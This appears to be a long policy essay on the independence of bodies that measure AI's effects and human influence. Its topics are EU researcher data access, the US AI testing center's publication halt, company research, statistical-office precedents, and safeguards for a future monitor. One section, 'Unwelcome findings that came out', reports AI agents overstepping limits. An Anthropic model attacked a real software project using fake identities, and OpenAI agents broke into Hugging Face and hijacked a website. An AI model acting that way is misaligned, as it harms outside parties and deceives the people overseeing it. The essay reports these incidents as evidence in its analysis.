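Vetted access opened at the end of October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, before TikTok had to answer it. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its research status or said enough about its independence and data security. Two members had taken part in an earlier pilot on data access, so inexperience alone does not explain the rejection.

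The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that none of them had received any data. A researcher who wanted to study an election that spring would have been better served by the old CrowdTangle, though new procedures often start slowly and regulators were still writing guidance.

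Enforcement has gone further on public data. In December 2025, X received the first fine under the DSA. One of the three grounds was that it had obstructed researchers' access, partly through terms that banned scraping. The online shop AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments. The maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

X challenged its fine in court but also submitted a plan to comply. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That September the US government said it would join X's effort to overturn the fine, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. The EU can therefore expect diplomatic pressure when it enforces researchers' rights against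 an American company.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which extends the law's duty to share data with researchers to an AI company.

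## AI monitors today: who measures human influence, and who could stop them

No organisation yet publishes a regular measure of how much people still decide. Several publish relevant evidence, such as how many firms use AI or what people ask chatbots to do. Most of these organisations depend on a government or an AI company for their leaders, money or data.

| Producer | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who supplies the data |
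|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, survey of firms' AI use | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Firms that choose to reply |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed in 2026 | The Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | Congress | AI companies, voluntarily, and its own tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK science ministry | The UK government | AI companies, voluntarily, and its own tests and surveys |
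| Research teams at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | The company | The company's own usage logs |
| METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems | Its own board | Donors | Its own experiments, on models that companies provide |

### What they measure

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of US businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms answered yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17 percent. The newer question is better, because many firms use AI for marketing or accounting. But anyone who joined the two series without reading the notes would think AI use had jumped within weeks.

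Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The survey does not measure what the AI decides, so a firm that corrects its emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets AI choose whom to hire.

The US and UK government bodies mainly test AI models' capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The UK institute also studies some effects on people. In December 2025 it reported that about a third of the UK adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year.

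METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This describes what people could delegate, which may differ widely from what they do delegate. METR's 2025 experiment is more useful for measuring influence. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI systems have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment still matters, because a survey that asked people how much they decide for themselves could be just as wrong.

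Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to publishing a regular series. Its Economic Index, first published in February 2025, uses a Claude model to sort samples of conversations by job task and by how the user and the AI share the work. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over the task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if they work on it together. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 49 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 77 percent of those from businesses that had built Claude into their own software.

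A combined figure would depend on the mix of users. If consumers account for 80 percent of usage and businesses for 20 percent, overall automation is

0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 77 = 54.6 percent

If the two groups become the same size, it rises to 63 percent, even though neither has changed its behaviour. The automation figure also includes work that users check afterwards.

OpenAI's economists and academic colleagues published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025. About half of the messages they classified asked for information or advice, and about 40 percent asked ChatGPT to carry out a task. A person who asks for advice still formally makes the decision, but may follow the answer every time. Researchers cannot tell from the logs whether this happens, because the logs don't record what the person does after the conversation.

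Anthropic researchers and two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* made the most direct attempt to measure influence. In January 2026 they published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, using an AI classifier to find exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But potentially distorting conversations became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than other conversations, so user satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

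That study covers individuals who use one company's product. It does not show whether a ministry's officials can still overrule its software, or whether a government that needs fewer workers also listens less to voters. The pilot study of AI-written government documents covers institutions, but it examines only the documents' wording.

### The US center's new remit

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was to test AI models for risks to national security, examine foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national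 security".

The government changed the center's remit, which the rules on professional independence allow. It announced the change, and the center went on testing models. But a testing body that must also oppose foreign regulation has a reason to prefer some results, since evidence of danger in an American model would help regulators abroad.

The center continued to publish. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones, were easier to hijack and repeated the Chinese government's narratives more often. These results suited the administration, so publishing them is weak evidence that the center could have published unwelcome findings.

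In 2026 the center lost two directors in about three months. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he started. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*) reported that nobody gave a reason, so Fall's departure is not evidence of pressure. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became the center's acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

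### Reports the center stopped publishing

The administration reportedly told the center in the first half of 2026 to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on several people familiar with the matter. National security can justify some secrecy, because a detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks could help someone choose a model for an attack. But it does not obviously require the center to withhold a summary, or the results for models that anyone can already download and test.

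Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent a letter asking for the research to resume "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that high-quality published work helps American developers compete. He addressed the letter to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick, whose department formally housed the center, received a copy.

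Budd had reason to write to the White House, since Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios in about April to co-manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

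By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

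The center could use the money. Its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget and one-seventieth of what the Bureau of Labor Statistics receives. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, lawmakers also tried to add funding to a separate bill in June 2026, but a procedural rule kept them from formally introducing their amendments.

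Whether the center has suppressed results depends on what work it had finished. If the *Wall Street Journal* report is correct, the halt in 2026 interfered with what the center could release. Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a finding.

The evidence is less clear for Chinese propaganda. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) left findings on content manipulation out of its latest publication, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026). CAISI may have stopped running those tests, which would mean its remit had narrowed, or it may have run them and withheld the results. A public list of the tests it had begun would show which happened.

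Outsiders can't see the government's test plans either. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release, in which the center has a role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework had not been published. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents. A statistical office that kept its methods secret like this would break the UN's principles, but those principles do not cover bodies that test AI models.

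### OpenAI's economists

An AI company that studies its own effects can control what gets published without publicly overruling anyone. In December 2025 *Wired*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked on the ChatGPT usage study, had left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left.

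OpenAI rejected this account of its work and said its economists rigorously analyze possible disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because the company releases the technology, it also has to work on solutions, not only publish research about problems.

Nobody has named a finished paper that OpenAI blocked, so the evidence points only to a general reluctance to publish. A company also has more freedom than a statistical office to choose what its employees study. Even so, it can mislead by publishing only some of its accurate studies. Suppose five equally good studies estimate AI's effect on employment at −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 percent, an average of zero. If the company publishes only the three that show no loss, the published average is +2 percent, even though none of them contains a false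 number.

An earlier complaint about publication came from Miles Brundage, who led the team that advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI and left in October 2024. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company but had found OpenAI's too tight. OpenAI broke up his team and moved the team's economists under the chief economist, Fortune (2024) reported.

The companies' interests can also lead them to overstate AI's effects. A high estimate of how much work AI can do may alarm regulators, but it also attracts customers and investors. Readers therefore cannot correct a company's figures by assuming it always understates those effects.

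### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. One recipient was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI used it to request private messages about a California AI safety law as well as information about Musk.

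Another went to The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. He also said insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal step in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was paying its critics. Encode and The Midas Project both said he was not. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, but that hardly explains a request for messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

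These groups campaign more than they monitor, and none publishes a data series that OpenAI could have stopped. But a small research group could receive the same demands. If it had promised confidentiality to employees who described how much their firms delegate to AI, a subpoena for its correspondence would threaten that promise. Most private monitors lack the legal protection that statistical offices have for respondents' data.

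### Unwelcome findings that came out

The UK AI Security Institute published a finding in 2026 that embarrassed both an AI company and the institute. In a July test, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and used "multiple fake identities", as Irwin (2026) notes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The institute had run the test with internet access on and some safeguards off. It reported that no harm had resulted, and published a further investigation in October. Anthropic also examined the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

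This is better evidence of independence than the US center's report on DeepSeek, because publishing could have hurt the institute. It relies on companies such as Anthropic for early access to models, and the report also exposed a failure in the institute's own precautions. But no one has shown that Anthropic tried to stop publication, so the case does not show what would happen if a company did.

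In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had to rely on OpenAI for evidence about the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI could have refused to provide it. When no outsider is involved, a company can also delay disclosure. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI executives learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it "under wraps", according to a news agency report that Irwin cites. The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as an unfinished investigation, but outsiders had no release calendar that would have revealed the delay.

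### Why a price index is easier to defend

Alberto Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation figures because shops display their prices to everyone. With an AI system, only the company and the customer have a record of their conversations. The company can change how it classifies conversations or stop publishing the results, just as social media companies withdrew data from researchers. It also has a good reason to refuse outsiders access, since the logs contain medical questions, business plans and other confidential material. An outsider who doubts Anthropic's automation figure can recalculate it from the summary data the company releases, but cannot read the conversations to check whether they were labelled correctly.

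Outsiders can still run surveys and experiments, but they are slower and more expensive than copying prices from a website. They also need the cooperation of firms and officials, who may not want to admit how little they check.

People can also disagree about what counts as human influence. Suppose an AI system reads 100 medical scans, and a doctor changes five of the results and signs off on all of them. A person made all 100 decisions if a signature counts as a decision, but only five if the doctor has to change the result. Five may be too low, because the doctor could have studied every scan carefully and agreed with the other 95 results. A monitor could check how carefully the doctor reviews results by slipping in some scans with AI results known to be wrong and counting how many the doctor catches. This would require the hospital's permission and great care to protect patients.

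A company or minister who dislikes the figure of five can therefore propose 100 instead. Price statisticians also argue about definitions, but they have decades of experience and a unit, money, that everyone accepts.

A new monitor would also have no earlier figures to compare its first ones with, and a baseline is becoming harder to record. In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning its experiment with programmers, partly because many no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI. Those still willing were probably not typical, which made the comparison between work with and without AI unreliable.

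A change in official vocabulary can make survey results hard to compare over time. The US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. If the Census Bureau adopted the new term in its surveys, firms that use a simple chatbot might start to answer no when asked whether they use the technology.

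AI monitors also need AI to do their work, because nobody can read millions of conversations. If *p* is the true share of cases, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* the share of ordinary conversations it flags by mistake, the measured share is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a sample of 1.3 million conversations contains 1,000 severe cases and the classifier catches them all. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it adds about 1,300 false cases, and the reported total is more than twice the true number. A better classifier that halved the false alarms would lower that total by more than a quarter, even if nothing had changed for users. The monitor would have to run both versions on the same conversations for a time, as statistical offices do when they change a method.

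Anthropic's studies use its own models to classify conversations with its own models. No one has shown that this biases the results in Anthropic's favour, and researchers compare samples with human judgements. An outside monitor could use a different company's model, but it would also be reporting on the few companies that make the most capable ones. Any of these companies could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change it without notice.

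A monitor would also have fewer people ready to defend it. Investors, employers and pensioners complain when a price index is wrong because they lose money, but no pension or bond depends on a measure of human influence. The monitor's main defenders would be legislators, courts, journalists and universities, which are among the institutions that could lose influence in gradual disempowerment. A government that relies on AI companies for tax revenue and military systems would find it hard to confront them over data. A parliamentary committee might even read the monitor's findings in a summary written by one of the AI systems it studies.

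This last difficulty is a prediction, and the events of 2026 give it only limited support. Ordinary politics can explain why a government would want to control a testing center, just as it explains the pressure on statistical offices long before AI. Legislators from both parties noticed when the center's reports stopped and asked for them to resume. In early November 2026, more than four months after Budd's letter, the center was still not publishing its research.

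## Which protections held and which failed

No AI monitor has yet faced a long fight with a government, so the evidence on what would protect one comes mostly from the older cases. A protection can prevent interference, expose it afterwards or do neither. Very few protections in these cases prevented interference, and exposure took from a day to several years.

| Protection | Where it existed | What it did | Time until exposure |
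|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | US labor commissioner, without removal for cause | Neither prevented nor exposed the dismissal | Same day, because the president announced it |
| Sole responsibility for methods | Greece in 2010, under a self-regulatory code; US statistical agencies | The Greek figures stood; the US ban on noise went ahead | At once in the United States |
| Release calendar | Argentina and the United States in 2026 | Exposed delays without preventing them | Before the due date |
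| Outside audit | Greece; World Bank | Raised doubts in Greece; confirmed what staff reported at the Bank | Nearly four years after Greece joined the euro; nearly three years at the Bank |
| Independent duplicate measurement | Argentina from 2007 | Exposed the false index without ending it | Rival figures within a year |
| Published data and methods | Argentina in 2026; World Bank | Showed the effect of the old weights; missed the altered Chinese data | Days in Argentina |
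| Secure funding | None of the cases | Untested | Untested |
| Legal defence of staff | Greece; Argentina | Overturned penalties without preventing them | Nine years from Georgiou's conviction to its annulment |

How quickly outsiders noticed interference depended mostly on what had changed. They can see when a government dismisses an official or postpones a release, but altered data are harder to detect because they look like any other data.

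Formal checks also did less than they appear to in the table. Both of Greece's large corrections followed a change of government, and the World Bank's auditors interviewed the team after employees had come forward. An auditor without the original records needs an insider who will explain the numbers. This is a reason to protect junior staff, who know the data best and are often the easiest to get rid of.

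Dividing the work among many people probably helped too, though no law on independence requires it. Replacing the US labor commissioner did not change the jobs figures. Argentina's government had to remove about ten people to take over the price index, and those removals left witnesses who later testified.

A release calendar is the easiest of these protections to set up. Prévost (2019), in *Measuring the formal and informal independence of National Statistical Offices*, counts it among the informal tools of independence. The American Statistical Association could object within a week of Argentina's postponement because INDEC had announced the date months before. But a calendar covers only what an office has already promised to publish, so it would not have revealed a study that OpenAI's economists never began.

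Duplicate measurement gives the public an alternative to the official figure. In June 2022 a group of researchers put Turkish inflation at 160 percent, twice the official 79 percent, and in a survey seven out of ten Turks trusted the group's figures over the government's. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, take these numbers from *The Economist*. The survey is better evidence that Turks distrusted the government than that the 160 percent figure was right.

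These cases include only interference that somebody discovered, so they make exposure look more common and quicker than it is. They also leave out attempts that were deterred. If a minister never asks for a more favorable number because the law would make the request futile, there is no record that the protection worked. Counting scandals therefore cannot show how well any protection works. It would be better to measure every country in the same way, whether or not anyone has caught its government interfering.

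### Night lights and overstated growth

Satellites photograph the whole world at night, and places usually get brighter as their economies grow. No government controls the pictures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used them to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measures how free each was using an index of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, a US organisation.

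The test concerns the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, which is the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 percent change in brightness. In simplified form,

ln(GDP) = *a* + (*b* + *c* × autocracy) × ln(light)

where *b* is the elasticity in a fully free country and *c* is the amount it rises with each step towards autocracy. If every government reported honestly and light tracked output equally well everywhere, *c* would be zero. The full model also removes fixed differences between countries and shocks that hit all countries in one year, as *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) explains, and it allows for a direct link between democracy and GDP.

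Martinez found that *c* was positive. If lights growing 10 percent brighter go with 3 percent more GDP in a democracy, an autocracy with the same change in lights would report about 4 percent more. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49 percent over 20 years would appear to have grown by 70 percent.

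Light and output can diverge even when governments report honestly. For example, a country that moves from factories into banking can grow without getting much brighter. Martinez checked many such differences, including economic structure and level of development, and the pattern remained. It was also stronger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In autocracies, the gap between reported GDP and the estimate from lights widened just before elections.

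In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez explains that autocracies avoid inflating the parts of GDP that third parties can check, such as international trade, where one country's exports appear in another's import records. The excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside verifies. This is the most useful result for designing protections because it suggests that duplicate measurement can deter falsification as well as expose it.

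Wasteful spending could also produce some of the same pattern. National accounts generally value government services at what they cost, so if an autocracy spends money on a ministry that achieves little, GDP rises but night-time light may not, even though every entry in the accounts is true.

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, object that the relation between light and GDP varies widely between countries, depending on electrification, latitude and how people use light at night. They let each of 132 countries have its own elasticity and got much smaller estimates of manipulation than an earlier version of Martinez's study. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) supports the general point, finding that the elasticity also depends on noise in the light data, the size of the area studied and how unevenly activity is spread within it. It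 recommends separate calibration where the relation differs. The older satellites also recorded brightness on a scale that stopped at 63, so a city centre already at 63 could not get any brighter in the data.

Chan and colleagues also looked for manipulation in democracies. When official growth exceeded the growth implied by night-time lights by 1 percent, the share of people intending to vote for the government later rose by about half a percent. They interpret this as a political reward for false figures, but support could also have risen because voters were pleased with real growth that the lights missed.

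Autocracies probably overstate growth on average. The 35 percent figure is less certain and may well be too high, and it does not prove that any particular government did so. The study also compares whole political systems, so it does not show how much an independent statistical office reduces overstatement. Some democracies have such an office, but democracies also have opposition parties, courts and a freer press.

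### Legal independence and accurate figures

Briviba and colleagues tried to isolate the statistical office's contribution. They used night lights to predict the GDP of 195 countries from 2013 to 2019, treated the gap between official and predicted GDP as possible manipulation, and compared that gap with each country's institutions. To their surprise, the independence of the statistical office made no detectable difference to the gap in their main results.

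This is weak evidence that independence does not matter. The measure of independence covered only African countries, which left 110 observations for over-reporting and 51 for under-reporting. With a different measure of brightness, greater independence was associated with clearly less under-reporting.

The gap between official GDP and the GDP predicted from night-time lights is a poor measure of manipulation. The main test compares a country's total GDP with its average brightness, so a large country with a lot of empty land can look like an over-reporter. In the most extreme case, official GDP was about 20 times the prediction, and no government overstates GDP by that much. Because so much besides manipulation affects the gap, a real effect of agency independence could easily go undetected. Briviba and colleagues also warn against reading their results as causal.

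The World Bank's *Navigating independence and relevance national statistical offices* uses the same African index and reports a positive link between independence and statistical performance. Its performance scores mainly measure things like coverage, openness and the use of data, so an office can score well and still publish a false number. The link may also arise because better-run countries have both independent offices and good statistics, without one causing the other.

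Prévost measured the laws themselves across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The formal score, out of 100, covers the wording of the law, the statistical office's place in government, the rules for appointing and dismissing its head, authority over methods and releases, access to other agencies' data, and the role of a statistical council. An informal score covers practices such as codes of conduct, quality checks and release calendars.

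| Country | Formal score | Informal score |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 95 | 90 |
| Hungary | 82.5 | 78.75 |
| Turkey | 65 | 36.6 |
| United States (Census Bureau) | 27.5 | 51.6 |
| Germany | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Japan | 17.5 | 10 |
| Average | 60.85 | 67.43 |

Greece came first because it rewrote its law after the deficit scandal. The former communist countries also scored well, since they had to build their offices from scratch and had Eurostat's help. Strong laws are thus often a response to past trouble, so comparing countries by their laws can make the laws look less effective than they are. Prévost did not test the scores against the accuracy of any figures and warns that a good law or website may not match what happens inside an office.

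### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

A law allowing removal only for cause is the obvious remedy for a dismissal like McEntarfer's, but in the United States such a law may now be unconstitutional. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the FTC, the consumer protection agency, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

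In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases against businesses and sues in federal court. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from such dismissal.

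One democratic argument for this is that voters can punish a president for what an agency does only if the president controls it. The three dissenting justices answered that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, and asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt.

The labor statistics commissioner already had no such protection, but the ruling affects whether Congress could add it, which is uncertain. The Court said that not every office created by Congress has executive power, and it cited an earlier case that treated "investigative and informative" work as an aid to lawmaking. A bureau that only collects and publishes figures could claim to do this kind of work, since it issues no rules for businesses and punishes nobody.

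On the other side, the commissioner runs a bureau inside the Department of Labor, and the Court held that anyone under the president's general administrative control must be removable. Removal protection is also harder to defend for a single commissioner than for a board, and in 2020 the Court had already struck it down for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Census Bureau's case is weaker still, because the law requires people to answer the census and some of its surveys, and enforcing that duty looks like executive power.

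The ruling may also affect lower-ranking officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), older decisions let Congress limit the removal of some officials whom a department head appoints. The new ruling leaves it unclear whether those limits survive. It may also weaken the legal basis for civil servants' job protection, which matters for statistics because career staff compile the figures and run several of the smaller agencies.

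Congress can still require the Senate's consent to appointments, set procedures an agency must follow, and give power to a board that cannot act without a quorum. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. Congress could therefore probably write into law the release calendar and the duty to announce changes of method, instead of leaving them to a directive that the president's own budget office can rewrite. It could also place a body in the legislative branch, like the Congressional Budget Office. The president cannot dismiss that office's director, but either house of Congress can.

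### Laws that governments ignore

Even where rules that allow removal only for cause are lawful, a sceptic can argue that they survive only under governments that would have behaved well anyway. Turkey supports this view, since its law scored above the OECD average in 2019 and its president still fired the head of statistics less than three years later. Germany scored near the bottom, yet none of the best-known scandals happened there. On this view, customs, courts and voters protect statistics, and the law reflects restraint that already exists.

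Defenders of legal protections usually reply that laws make interference slower, harder and easier to see. In Argentina, the confidentiality law stopped Moreno until the government replaced the head of the price index by a published decree, and that decree became part of the case that convicted Moreno. In Greece, Georgiou's opponents spent years in court but never changed the deficit figure.

Comparing countries cannot settle whether legal protections work, because a government's attitude and its laws vary together. A comparison within one government is more informative, and the United States provided one in August 2025. Trump dismissed McEntarfer on August 1 and announced the dismissal of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on August 25. The law allowed Cook's removal only for cause, so Trump had to give a reason. He cited allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denied.

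McEntarfer lost her job that day. Cook, whom the same president tried to fire in the same month under a different law, stayed in office while the courts considered her case. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let Cook answer the accusation against her.

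The comparison is imperfect, because investors care more about the Federal Reserve than about the labor bureau, and the Court exempted the Fed because of a history that no statistical agency shares. A law also needs judges willing to enforce it. But the law did make a difference here, contrary to the sceptic's claim that it makes none when a president wants someone gone.

Protections also have drawbacks. A fixed term protects whoever holds the post, including a loyalist. If Argentina's government had appointed Paglieri under a strict removal rule, its successor might have struggled to replace her. Rules can also be used against statisticians, as when Georgiou was convicted for what the ISI regards as following the European Code of Practice.

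Exposing interference does not stop it when the government gains whether or not anyone believes the number. Argentina's government, for example, paid less on its inflation-linked bonds by understating inflation. Exposure helped more where an outside body could act on it. Greece needed loans from the euro area and answered to a European court, while Argentina was not seeking IMF loans when the IMF censured it.

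## How an AI monitor could be protected

Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year on the recommendation of an AI system. Its staff examine 50,000 files individually and change the outcome in 4,000 of them. An AI monitor would report that people examined 5 percent of the decisions. The minister and the company that sold the system would both prefer a larger number, and they could get one without altering any records.

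### How 5 percent becomes 96 percent

The simplest way to inflate the share of decisions reported as reviewed is to count bulk approvals. Suppose the agency's software shows 200 recommendations per screen, with a button that approves them all. Staff who pressed it 4,550 times a year would approve 910,000 decisions. With the 50,000 files that staff examined, the agency could report that it had reviewed 960,000 of 1 million decisions, or 96 percent. At 30 seconds a screen, one employee could do all the bulk approvals in about 38 hours.

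Staff changed 8 percent of the files they examined, but only 0.4 percent of the decisions they "reviewed". A reader who sees both rates may suspect that most of the reviews were superficial. But the agency could present the 0.4 percent as proof that the AI system is almost always right, so the new definition would improve two figures at once.

To test that claim, trained caseworkers could examine a random sample of 2,000 of the 950,000 decisions that nobody had examined individually. If they would change 3 percent of the sample, reviewing all 950,000 would change about 28,500 decisions a year, give or take 7,000. At half an hour a file, checking the sample would take one person about seven months. The 8 percent rate cannot replace this check, because staff tend to open the files that already look doubtful.

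An agency can also have a legal motive for using the looser definition. In the UK, people have a right to human intervention when a "solely automated" decision seriously affects them, and human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, says this review must be more than a token gesture. But Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's guide, cites research showing that reviewers frequently rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations.

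Each of the six routes of interference could hide the 5 percent figure.

| Route | What happens to the figure | Rule that would block or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and definitions | Bulk approval counts as review, and 5 percent becomes 96 | Fixed definitions, changed only with notice and an overlapping series |
| Source data | The agency supplies only 100,000 "complex" decisions, including all the examined ones, and 5 percent becomes 50 | A legal right to the full records, and a second producer abroad |
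| Release | The report comes out after an election | A release calendar |
| Money and staff | The monitor cannot afford its own check and repeats the agency's number | Funding set for several years |
| Appointment and dismissal | A new head adopts the agency's definition | Appointment by more than one authority |
| Attacks on the producer | The software company sues the analysts, and the monitor drops the figure | Paid legal defence |

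Nobody has tried this set of rules on an AI monitor. The case for most of them is inferred from what happened to statistical agencies, though some have precedents in existing law.

### Definitions, dates and records

Clicking through items in bulk must not count as having "examined" them. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is a starting point for the definition. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, reviewers should have the training to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks, and designing the system does not count as reviewing its decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

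California lawmakers wrote a stricter test for employers. Under a June 2026 version of the California Legislature's *SB 947*, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person investigate independently and gather supporting evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The legislature then sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom with a start date of July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). On 30 September, Newsom signed a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

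A monitor could combine these tests by counting a decision as examined only if a trained person opened the file, looked at evidence other than the AI's recommendation, had the authority to change the outcome and recorded a reason. This combination is an inference from the two texts. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, also supports shared definitions. She asked senators in July 2026 for standard ones "so that we compare apples to apples" in measuring AI's effect on work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

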